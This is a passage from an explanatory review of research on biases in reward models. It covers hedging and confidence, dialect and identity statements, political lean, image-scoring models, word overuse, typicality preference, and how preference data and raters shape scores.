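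Here the reward models do have a preference of their own, but the pairs differ in more than wording. A vague answer and a specific one contain different information, and someone who wants an overview might reasonably choose breadth. Layout may also affect the scores, since in the paper's main example the vague version is a bulleted list and the specific version is in paragraphs. In a separate test, the same reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs. The judges were three of the paper's own authors, because the questions required expertise. Their agreement with each other was 85.7%, higher than the jargon raters', but they knew what the study was designed to test.

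In the paper's other tests, reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models' preference for structured layouts mostly matched people's.

Overconfidence has the best support in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found it in five strong ones. The results on jargon and vagueness still come only from four reward models trained on data from 2024, and the ranking of plain statements above emphatic ones was found in only one model, from about 2023.

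### When a hedge deserves a lower score

A needless hedge makes an answer worse. If someone asks for the capital of France, "I'm not sure, maybe it's Paris" should score below "Paris", because the hedge prompts the reader to check something that didn't need checking.

The trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran gives a simple way to work out when a hedge helps. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. If an answer has probability p of being right, relying on it is worth

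p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points on average. A hedge that persuades the player to look it up instead is therefore worth 1 − 2p, which is positive when p is below one half. At the 32% accuracy of the hedged answers in the multiple-choice test, a hedge would be worth 0.36 points. If a wrong answer cost nine times as much as a right one gained, as it might with the dose of a drug, a hedge would help whenever p was below 90%.

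Other rounds of the game tested misleading hedges and words of certainty. Players who saw hedges only on wrong answers and words of certainty only on right ones made the right decision 97% of the time. A second group saw hedges on five right answers among the first 20 questions. Their accuracy was 66% in the misleading rounds and 98% later. A third group instead saw words of certainty on five wrong answers, and their accuracy was 76% in the misleading rounds and 86% later. False certainty therefore did less harm than needless hedges at first, but its harm lasted longer. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 25 players and the team excluded the lowest-scoring fifth.

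A good reward model would lower the score of a right answer for hedging and raise the score of a wrong one. The openings test can't show whether a reward model does this, because its replies contained no answer to be right or wrong. The test with confidence numbers comes closer, and there the reward models failed on the worse answers. (Some of those answers may have been correct but less helpful, in which case high confidence was justified.)

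The reward model doesn't need to know how sure the assistant was. Suppose a hedge costs g points on a right answer and earns h points on a wrong one. An assistant with probability p of being right then scores better on average by hedging when

(1 − p) × h > p × g.

If g and h are equal, hedging raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. With a larger h, hedging also raises it at higher values of p, which suits questions where mistakes are serious. Under a flat penalty, h is negative, so the assistant scores better without the hedge even when its answer is almost certainly wrong.

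## Matched texts that differ in social group, dialect or politics

An answer can point to a social group without naming it, through dialect, a remark about who is writing, or a political opinion. Researchers have used reward models to score matched texts that differ in one of these ways. None of the studies below asked people to judge the matched versions, so the argument against a gap in scores relies on fairness.

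### Dialect

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. It has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. For example, speakers can leave out "is", as in "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 reward models handle AAL and White Mainstream English, which other researchers call Standard American English.

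Most of their material came from RewardBench. After removing items with code, the team had 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Software translated the prompts and answers into AAL using ten rules for grammar and ten for spelling words as speakers pronounce them. In earlier research, AAL speakers had checked these rules and rated the spelling software's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

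All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after the texts were translated from mainstream English into African American Language (AAL). Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model chose a refusal, but when the prompt and answers were in AAL, it chose the answer that gave the PIN away.

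The team describes this as weaker agreement with human preferences, but the test has limited evidence of those preferences. Raters provided some of RewardBench's labels, and others rest on the assumption that a strong language model's answer is better than a weak one's. All the labels were made for the original texts, so the test relies on translation not changing which answer is better. No AAL speaker judged the translated pairs.

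Mire and colleagues also compared each answer's score before and after translation. Every reward model scored the mainstream version higher on average, with Cohen's d ranging from 0.44 to 1.03 and averaging 0.68. If d is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps, as is common for paired texts, a typical model scored the mainstream version higher in about three quarters of pairs.

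The result didn't hold for text that people wrote. The test used 2,365 pairs in which the AAL version came from tweets, other online sources or recorded speech, and a person had rewritten it in mainstream English. Nine reward models scored the AAL version higher, six scored it lower, and two showed no significant difference.

Mire and colleagues attribute much of this discrepancy to the human-written texts, which are mostly social media posts without a prompt and so are unlike the answers that reward models usually score. But the translations could also contribute. One translated answer contains "uploat" for "upload", which follows pronunciation but which few people would type. A reward model that penalizes any odd spelling would penalize this one too. Scoring the same answers with an equal number of ordinary typing errors would show how much of the penalty is specific to AAL.

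The direction of translation also differs. The original is the mainstream text on RewardBench and the AAL text in the human-written pairs. If reward models score original writing above reworked writing, that alone would make the two results differ.

Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models favour replies in the user's own dialect by scoring the AAL and mainstream versions of each answer after both an AAL prompt and a mainstream one. The mainstream reply scored higher after both prompts for all 17 models. The average effect was 0.57 after an AAL prompt and 0.62 after a mainstream prompt, so the user's dialect made very little difference. They conclude that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English. That follows if the penalty is real, but the test used the same machine-translated answers, so the doubts about their spelling also apply here.

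It's unclear whether users want replies in African American Language (AAL). Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English. Some speakers may still want replies in AAL, and a reward model that penalizes AAL regardless of the user would make those replies less likely.

A newer test found much smaller effects. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) used ten reward models of 3 to 70 billion parameters to score reasoning problems in versions that differed only in dialect and had the same correct answer. Eight of the ten models had an average gap that differed significantly from zero, but when Elle pooled the models, no task had an effect above 0.25. The direction depended on the task. Problems about algorithms scored higher in mainstream English, while logic and planning problems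 scored slightly higher in AAL. In a pair of reward models from AI2, the average gap reversed after instruction tuning.

Elle's results don't contradict the penalty that Mire and colleagues found when they changed the answer, because Elle changed the question instead. A reward model could give lower scores to an assistant's replies when they are in AAL, yet score replies nearly the same whether or not the user's question is in AAL.

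### Statements of race and gender

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, used explicit statements of identity. They put a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." at the start of an answer and left the rest alone. (The abstract calls these query prefixes, but in the experiments they come before the answer, not before the user's question.)

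The team trained reward models from seven base models with up to 13 billion parameters. Some of the preference data came from four Reddit forums, with upvotes used in place of raters' choices, and the rest came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Unlike most reward models, these read both answers together. The team scored each pair in both orders and took the higher-scoring order as the model's choice.

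The paper defines two measures. Auto-influence compares two copies of one answer that differ only in the opening sentence:

winrate deviation = share of comparisons that the first sentence wins − 0.5.

Cross-influence uses a better and a worse answer, and measures how far the added sentences change the reward model's accuracy:

accuracy deviation = accuracy with the sentences − accuracy without them.

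Both are zero for a reward model that ignores the sentences. The team's main example is a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on data from a legal advice forum. When the answers were identical, "I am a woman." scored higher than "I am a man." in 90% of comparisons, and "I am black." scored higher than "I am white." in 79%. The model's accuracy was 79% without any added sentence, and the table shows its accuracy with the sentences added.

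| Added to the better answer | Added to the worse answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "I am a woman." | −18.0 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 |
| Nothing | "I am black." | −15.2 |
| "I am white." | "I am black." | −10.2 |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | +7.2 |

The 90% win rate makes the gender effect look larger than it is, because even a tiny advantage decides every comparison between otherwise identical answers. When the answers really differ, swapping "man" and "woman" changes the outcome in a minority of cases. That is still a large effect, given that the sentence containing the swapped word has nothing to do with the quality of the legal advice.

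The largest drops come from comparing a statement of identity with no statement at all, rather than from comparing two groups. The paper's summary figures combine both kinds of comparison. For gender, the average size of the winrate deviation ranged from 0.36 to 0.48 across the seven base models, where 0.5 is the maximum. Two of the three comparisons in that average are against an answer with nothing added, so a reward model that always favoured a personal statement and treated men and women alike would get 0.33.

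The direction of the bias depended on the preference data. Reward models trained on Reddit data consistently favoured "woman" over "man" and tended to rank "black" above "hispanic" and "hispanic" above "white". Those trained on Anthropic's data mostly favoured answers with nothing added. Among the racial statements, "white" tended to rank first and "black" last, though the team calls these results noisy.

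To check how much the base models contributed, the team asked them directly which of two responses was better. Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon 7B did the reverse. After training on Reddit data, their preferences became similar, so the base model seems to matter less here than it did for agency and communion words. Forum commenters often say who they are, so models may learn more from the training data about such sentences than about how to rank "freedom" and "love".

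Kumar and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by adding altered copies of the training examples, a method called data augmentation. For each pair of answers, they added three copies with randomly chosen opening sentences and kept the original label. The opening sentences then no longer helped predict the label, so training would tend to make the reward model ignore them.

On a Llama 2 7B reward model, this augmentation brought the preferences between groups close to zero and greatly reduced the changes in accuracy. Overall accuracy hardly fell. Augmenting with race sentences also reduced the effect of gender sentences, though less than augmenting with gender sentences did. The augmented models strongly favoured answers with nothing added, even though random labelling gave those answers no advantage.

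The test's main weakness is that it doesn't resemble ordinary use. An assistant has no reason to open an answer with "I am a woman.", and a rater could reasonably reject the answer as false, so the team presents the sentences as a diagnostic tool. Each group also had only one wording, and the augmented models were trained and tested on the same style of sentence. The experiments did not test whether augmentation would help with subtler signals, such as names or dialect.

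### Political statements

Earlier research had found that language models move to the left during fine-tuning. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models contribute to this. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data then scored the statements, and all three gave the left-leaning ones a higher average score. The gap was larger in the larger models, but this is weak evidence that size is the cause, because there were only three models and their training data also differed.

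The team also trained 12 kinds of reward model on truthfulness data alone, combining three sizes of the base model Pythia with four datasets. The datasets covered everyday facts, school science, facts from Wikipedia, and questions that invite common misconceptions. About 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others was political, and the team removed the political material it found. Left-leaning statements still scored higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12.

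The size of the gap depended on the topic. In the table, a negative number means the left-leaning statement scored higher. Each number is the sum of the team's overall estimate and its estimate for that topic.

| Topic | Trained on ordinary preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
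| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns use different scales, so only their signs and the order of the topics are comparable. Each column pools several reward models that also differ in scale, so a model with widely spread scores may dominate the result.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether style could explain the results from truthfulness data. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negations, for example, a reward model could confuse the two. They fitted a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the left-leaning pattern on the everyday facts, which GPT-4 and Gemini had written, but not on the other three datasets. The cause of the remaining bias is unknown.

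A more basic problem is that the political statements aren't closely matched. One pair compares a left-leaning statement that investment in clean energy will create jobs and lead to a sustainable future with a right-leaning statement that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. These also differ in tone, and some reward models are known to score positive words higher. In a fairer pair, both statements would be hopeful. Some paired statements on climate change may also differ in accuracy, and a reward model should score a true claim above a false one even if one party dislikes the true one.

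These reward models date from 2023 and 2024, and later studies of political bias don't repeat the test. Elle's 2025 comparison with opinion surveys included two of the same three reward models but wasn't designed to measure left-right lean. Two 2026 studies examine assistants instead of reward models. *PoliticsBench* puts them through 20 role-played political situations. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* uses one template for both sides of a pair such as Obama and Reagan and asks for both a positive and a negative position on each, which removes much of the difference in tone. This design would also suit reward models.

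### Pictures of people

Developers also use reward models to train and filter image generators. These models score a picture against a text prompt, so the picture can show a person's social group without the prompt naming it. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on sets of pictures that differ mainly in the perceived race or gender of the person shown. They paired the pictures with words for occupations and for traits such as "honest" or "competent".

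Occupations produced the largest gender gaps. On average, they accounted for 27.4 of the 30 prompt words with the widest gaps, though that count depends partly on how many of the prompt words were occupations. The scores tended to follow employment statistics, with men's faces scoring higher for jobs that mostly men do and women's faces for jobs that mostly women do. The exceptions were all jobs that mostly women do but for which men's faces scored higher. The models HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of white people highest even for words such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked them highest for positive words and much lower for negative ones.

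These models partly measure how well a picture fits the words, so a high score isn't always favourable. For example, when the word is "dishonest", a high score for a picture of a Black man is the harmful result. The pictures are also less closely matched than two texts that differ by one word. Some differ in earrings, facial hair or background as well, which may affect the score.

### Comparison with the single-word rankings

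The names of many groups, including Black, gay and Jewish people, rank near the bottom when reward models score single words. Tests on matched texts don't consistently disadvantage the same groups. Black people are the clearest example, because most of the studies cover race. "I am black." raised an answer's score in reward models trained on Reddit data and tended to lower it in those trained on Anthropic's. African American Language (AAL) lowered the scores of machine-translated answers, but more often raised scores in text that people wrote. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), identical answers scored higher on average when the race in the prompt was white. None of these text experiments provides a comparison for gay or Jewish people.

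Most of the studies tested different reward models, which could explain some of the disagreement. Elle avoided this problem by scoring both single tokens and full problems with the same ten models. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than tokens found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. But in full problems about algorithms, the AAL version scored lower.

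"Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any dialect, so the token result may be weak evidence about dialect itself. It does show that a ranking of single words poorly predicts how a reward model will score sentences that contain them.

Even consistent results would cover three separate harms. The first is linguistic erasure, where a low score for a group's name may lead an assistant to leave the group out of an answer, such as a history of civil rights. Every reader of that answer loses information, whatever their group. Developers can't fix this by raising the name's score everywhere, because a low score is right when an answer uses the group's name as an insult.

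A penalty on dialect affects how an assistant writes and how well training works for people who write in that dialect. Many Black Americans don't use AAL, and an answer in AAL can be about anything. Whether an assistant writes in AAL is therefore separate from whether it discusses race and how fully and accurately it covers Black history.

The third harm is that members of a group may get worse answers to the same questions. To test for it, researchers have to change what the prompt reveals about the user and hold the answers fixed. A lower average score for one group's prompts isn't enough to establish harm. Suppose every possible answer scored 0.4 points lower when the user wrote in AAL. Only the gaps between answers' scores affect training, so the reward model would still push the assistant towards the same answers for both users.

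The harm arises when the score gaps between answers change, especially if a worse answer overtakes a better one. Elle scored only the correct answer to each problem, so those results can't show whether this happened. The four-point drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is more relevant evidence, although they translated the answers as well as the prompts. A cleaner test would translate only the prompt and check whether the reward model still ranked the same answers in the same order. Some changes in ranking would still be correct, because a question about cancer screening may need a different answer for a woman than for a man.

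## What the preference data and the raters contribute

A reward model can pick up a bias about a word from raters' choices in two ways. Raters may like or dislike the word itself, so that it sways them between two equally good answers. Or they may not care about it, and the word simply occurs more often in answers that they choose or reject for other reasons. In the first case, the reward model has described its raters accurately, and a developer who dislikes the result needs different raters or different guidelines. In the second, the reward model has blamed or credited the word for something else, and more varied data could correct it. A record of choices can't easily separate the two, since raters mark whole answers. (The base model's own associations can add to either.)

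### Words that raters may like

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more often than people do. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tried to find out why. They identified 21 such words by tracking biomedical abstracts over time and comparing them with abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote. ChatGPT used the words far more often than they appear in news text, Wikipedia or human-written abstracts, so its original training text is an unlikely source. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the words were especially common, which is evidence against the popular theory that they came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria. However, the samples, of about a million words each, are small for counting rare words. Their experiment with human judges was inconclusive.

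A follow-up paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Only the instruction-tuned version had received preference training. Juzek and Ward cut 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 in half and had each model continue the first halves, generating over two million words per model. The table shows some of the largest increases, in uses per million words.

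| Word | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nuanced" | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,342% |
| "firstly" | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| "reliance" | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,193% |
| "underscore" | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| "radar" | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,590% |

The percentages are less precise than they look. All the rates in the base model's column are close to multiples of 0.6, so 0.6 probably represents a single occurrence. If the base model had written "nuanced" twice, the increase would have been about half as large. It would still have been a clear increase, because the instruction-tuned model used the word about a hundred times. The result for "radar" is an accident of the sample, because several abstracts were about radar and only the instruction-tuned model stayed on the subject.

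Meta also taught the second model to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate preference training. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because none of the other steps is known to make a model overuse words. But instruction tuning trains a model on example answers, and if those examples often contained "nuanced", the model would learn to use the word more even if no rater preferred it. Comparing copies of one model saved just before and just after preference training would show whether that step causes the overuse.

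To test raters directly, Juzek and Ward built a score from the words in their list:

score of a text = sum over its words of (percentage increase / 1,000).

Each use of "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, while each use of "of", which rose by 2%, adds 0.002. The instruction-tuned Llama then wrote 500 abstracts from the keywords of each of 50 papers. The researchers removed abstracts that were too long, too short or contained one of the 21 notorious words. They then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring remaining abstracts for each paper and kept 30 pairs with large differences. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7, at nearly the same length.

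The study recruited 400 people online, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in these regions. Each person judged 20 of the pairs. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters preferred the word-rich abstract in 52.4% of them and the other abstract in 47.6%.

That is a small lead, and the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test gives p < 0.01, but it treats the ratings as independent, although they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, also estimates 52.4%, with a reported z of 33.2 and p < 0.001. But that z compares the estimate with zero, and the chance rate is 50%. The implied standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so comparing the estimate with 50% gives z of about 1.5 and p of about 0.13, which leaves chance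 as a plausible explanation.

People's choices also didn't follow the score. The score difference was largest in pairs where the word-rich abstract contained "nuanced", yet people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The overall average implies that about eight of the 30 pairs contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, as "delve" seemed to in their earlier experiment. If so, people may now react to such words differently from the raters whose choices trained the older chatbots, before the words became notorious.

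The exclusions removed 187 of the 400 people (46.8%), 158 of whom had failed attention checks. Juzek and Ward say this rate is normal for such studies, and the exclusion rules don't depend on which abstract a person chose. But the exclusions could still have hidden part of the effect, because they removed people who answered too fast, and the paper proposes that raters who skim may treat impressive words as a sign of quality. Nobody outside Meta knows how carefully its raters read, or whether they resemble these recruits.

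Even if the preference is real, it looks too small to explain the change in Llama. A 52.4% win rate is a lead of about 0.1 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. With that lead, the formula for the best possible assistant gives a 10% increase in the odds of the word-rich text at β = 1, and a 2.6-fold increase at β = 0.1. "Nuanced" rose 84-fold, even though people rejected it slightly more often than they chose it. Llama also wrote each abstract afresh, so the pairs differed in more than the listed words. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that raters like such words, and it gives little reason to think that their taste is the main cause of the overuse.

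### Familiar text

The base Llama almost never wrote "nuanced", so raters who liked the word would be favoring something unusual. Other evidence suggests that raters mostly prefer familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the typicality bias mentioned earlier, which is a preference for familiar text regardless of its quality. They cite the mere-exposure effect and evidence that people judge easily read text as more truthful.

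The paper represents the bias by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = true usefulness + α × log p0(y) + noise,

where p0(y) is the probability that a base model gives to answer y. Base models learn to predict a huge amount of human writing, so this probability is a rough measure of how typical a text is. If α is above zero, raters favour typical text.

To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. The team formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, so that differences in correctness couldn't explain which answer seemed more helpful. It then measured each answer's average log-probability per token. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality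 multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47.

A second check, on more data, used five base models and four preference datasets. For every combination of model and dataset, the model assigned the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 rather than people picked the better answer.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The clearer and better organised one is probably both more helpful and easier for a base model to predict. Length could contribute too, because raters often like longer answers, and later words in a long answer are easier to predict because they have more context. Part of α may therefore be a reasonable preference for clear or thorough writing.

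The link to frequency bias is also indirect, because *Verbalized Sampling* measures the probability of whole answers, not how common their words are. If the same α applied to one-word answers, a word ten times as probable as another would score 0.57 × 2.3, or about 1.3 points, higher and be preferred 79% of the time. The one-word rankings don't follow such a simple rule, since the most probable first words of an answer are not near the top. A preference for familiar text could still contribute to Christian and Kirk's team's finding of a modest and inconsistent frequency effect, especially because reward models start from networks that already encode how probable a text is.

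### Words that occur in rejected answers

Names of social groups are the most troubling possible example of the second cause. Reward models score some of them below random symbols as one-word answers, and it seems unlikely that raters dislike the names themselves that much. Christian and Kirk's team suggested that the names occur too often in answers that raters rejected, but did not test this.

The likely source is harmlessness data, for which raters choose the less harmful of two answers. Suppose a user asks for a joke that insults some group. One answer tells the joke and names the group, and the other says only "I can't help with that." Raters choose the refusal. If both answers named the group, the name would add the same amount to both scores and cancel out in the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model therefore learns about the name mainly from pairs in which only one answer contains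 it.

Here is an invented example. In 100 such pairs, half of the answers with the name are hateful and half are ordinary. Raters reject 45 of the 50 hateful answers and 25 of the 50 ordinary ones, so they have nothing against the name. Yet answers with the name lose 70% of their comparisons. Suppose the reward model can learn only one number, b, which it adds to the score of any answer that contains the name. Training moves b until the predicted win rate matches the data:

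sigmoid(b) = 0.30, so b = log(0.30 / 0.70) ≈ −0.85.

The offset then applies in every context. The reward model would predict a 30% chance that raters prefer an ordinary answer that names the group to an equally good answer that doesn't, although they would choose each half the time.

A reward model that detected hateful answers perfectly would avoid this mistake, lowering their scores by about 2.2 points and leaving the name's offset at zero. If it detected only 30 of the 50 hateful answers, answers with the name would still lose 43 of the other 70 comparisons, and the name would keep an offset of about −0.47. The size of the bias therefore depends on both the data and how well the model detects what is wrong with the rejected answers.

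This explanation accounts for the strange order of the one-word lists. Most meaningless fragments never appear in preference data, so training doesn't directly lower their scores, whereas group names may appear in many losing answers. It also accounts for names that score badly as both the best thing and the worst thing ever, since a fixed offset is the same for every question. It doesn't explain why one of Ray2333's models also puts so much computer code at the bottom.

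Toxicity classifiers, which label online comments as abusive or acceptable, provide a precedent. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on about 269,000 labelled comments from the CivilComments dataset. Their program then generated simple text patterns, kept those that reliably predicted a label, and selected ten, six of which contained names of social groups.

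A test of whether the classifiers relied on these patterns used a language model to rewrite comments, removing a pattern while keeping the meaning. For all ten patterns, the rewriting lowered the probability that each classifier gave to the associated label. When a comment contained several patterns, the program removed them together, so the effect of one name alone may be smaller. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still affected BERT.

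BERT classified 93% of comments correctly overall but only 59% in its worst combination of social group and label. Better pretraining didn't raise the lower figure, as RoBERTa, the stronger model, classified 56% correctly in its worst combination. These figures alone don't show whether the classifiers flagged acceptable comments as abusive or missed abusive ones.

Reward models could be less vulnerable than toxicity classifiers to learning a bias against a group's name, because they learn from pairs of answers, and a name that appears in both cancels out. Toxicity classifiers learn from one comment at a time. Testing this would require counting, for each name, how often an answer that contains it loses to one that doesn't. Christian and Kirk's team published no such count, and the dataset studies below deal with broader features of answers.

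### Which answers win in real preference data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for differences between chosen and rejected answers, without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one list in each pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists into a few recurring parts, found up to 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature in words, and a smaller model checked the description on other pairs.

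Finally, the team estimated how much each feature changed an answer's predicted win rate, holding length constant. The table shows some of the results. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, LMArena is the current name of Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment consists of conversations about people's values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
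|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

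The sustainability result comes from real data and closely resembles the invented example. The 34-point difference is between the win rates of answers that emphasise sustainability more than their rival and answers that emphasise it less. Since the order of the two answers was random, the answers that emphasised it more won about 33% of the time and the others about 67%. A reward model that learned nothing else about these answers would add an offset of about −0.7 for talk of sustainability, whatever the question.

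Movva and colleagues doubt that the raters disliked sustainability, because 75% of them described themselves as politically left or centre. In the examples the team read, the topic was unrelated to the user's question. Raters who wanted an answer to their question would reject an unrequested remark about eco-friendly options. A reward model could then wrongly mark down the topic even when someone asks about it.

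The raters' own views may still play some part. Sustainability was among the five features on which raters in this dataset differed most. If their preferences follow a normal distribution with the team's estimated mean and spread, about 10% of raters leaned towards answers that emphasised sustainability. But differences in what people had asked could produce the same variation.

Other results suggest that a reward model could learn such context-free rules and still predict raters' choices almost as well. When the team predicted those choices from the answers alone, the average AUC (the chance that a randomly picked winner gets a higher predicted value than a randomly picked loser) was 0.717. Adding the prompts raised it only to 0.726. Answers often repeat the important parts of a question, which may partly explain the small gain. But if ignoring the question barely harms predictions on the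 training data, training does little to teach a reward model when a topic is appropriate.

The datasets also contradict one another. Raters for HH-RLHF preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's users strongly opposed refusals, many of which were correct responses to toxic requests. Informal language tended to win on Reddit and LMArena but lose on PRISM. Developers often mix such datasets, so how a reward model scores a category of words may depend on the proportions of the mix. The disagreement over refusals also suggests a test of the harmlessness explanation. An answer that names a group in response to a hateful request would tend to win on LMArena, so if that explanation is right, a reward model trained only on LMArena should score group names higher than one trained on harmlessness data.

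Most of these findings are correlations, but in one experiment the team changed the training data. A reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on LMArena's votes chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of the safety items in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test (guessing would give 25%). The team then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the votes went most strongly against refusals. With the swapped labels, the reward model chose the safe answer in 46.2% of safety items, and its results on the rest of the test hardly changed. The base model was the same in both cases, so the change must have come from the raters' choices. The original reward model had learned users' real preference for unsafe content.

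### General rules and memorised exceptions

A feature can predict raters' choices in a dataset without affecting a reward model's scores on new answers. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training the same reward model 25 times, on different samples of the raters in PRISM and Community Alignment. Each pair of answers was in the training data of 20 of these models and absent from the other five. For each pair,

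memorisation = average predicted probability of the rater's choice when the pair was in training − average when it was not.

If the average is 0.9 with the pair in training and 0.4 without it, memorisation is the difference, 0.5. The models can reproduce that choice, but what they learn from other pairs favours the opposite one. The team then measured 84 features of the answers, including length, politeness and whether the answer complied with the request, and used them to predict these averages.

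The models did better on unseen pairs when the chosen answer complied with the request and the rejected one refused. When the rater had preferred the refusal, the models mostly had to memorise that preference. In PRISM, they showed the same pattern for some related features, such as disclaimers. The models also favoured longer and more complex answers, even where these were inappropriate. Compliance and length do help predict what raters choose, but the models relied on them in too many cases.

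The most heavily memorised pairs in PRISM often had a very short chosen answer, sometimes a single word. This matters for exhaustive token search, which scores only one-word answers. If these models are typical, reward models treat such answers as exceptions and score single words by rules learned from much longer text.

The strongest influence in PRISM was which chatbot had written the answer. The answers came from 21 chatbots, and although the reward models never saw the names, they favoured the style of the chatbots that raters tended to prefer. This gives words another way to gain reward by association. If a popular chatbot often writes "nuanced" and its answers win because they are good, the word could acquire a positive offset even if raters never notice it. The same mechanism could make words that chatbots use often spread from one model to another through preference data. Verhoeven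 and colleagues did not test individual words.

In Community Alignment, all answers came from one chatbot, so this couldn't happen. There, the models memorised more of the choices made by people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the team found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed. The team concludes that the models had learned an artefact of how the dataset was built.

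The reward models started from a small network, Llama 3.2 1B, though a scaled-down test with a larger Llama gave similar results. Each estimate for unseen pairs rests on only five models, and the features explained between a third and two thirds of the variation. The analysis finds associations, as the paper says, so it doesn't show which part of an answer caused its score.

### Refusal phrases in a benchmark

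Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first steps of their search on RewardBench 2. In its safety items, the pattern most closely tied to one label was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. An odds ratio compares the odds of a label with and without the pattern, so 1 means no connection. Nearly all the answers with this pattern had the same label, presumably "better", since the reward model that had learned to penalize refusals scored far below chance on these items.

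This pattern can distort the benchmark's scores. It can't explain why an existing reward model favours or penalises an apology, because a benchmark is not training data. A reward model that gave points to any answer containing "I'm sorry, but I can't" would do well on those items without detecting whether the request was dangerous. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't run any reward models on RewardBench 2, so they don't know how many score higher because of this.

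Their other experiments show why that step is necessary. In a dataset where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, a combination of words such as "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second had an odds ratio of 10 for contradiction, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. Of the ten patterns the program selected from that dataset, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same examples. So even with a complete count of group names in preference data, researchers would still have to test the reward model's scores.

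## What happens to assistants trained on these scores

Training an assistant on a reward model's scores can amplify biases in those scores. If the reward model scores a word slightly higher than the alternatives, the assistant may learn to use that word much more often.

### How a slight preference grows

The formula for the best possible assistant shows how much a small gap in scores can matter. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, dividing one probability by the other removes Z and leaves

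p(A) / p(B) = p0(A) / p0(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

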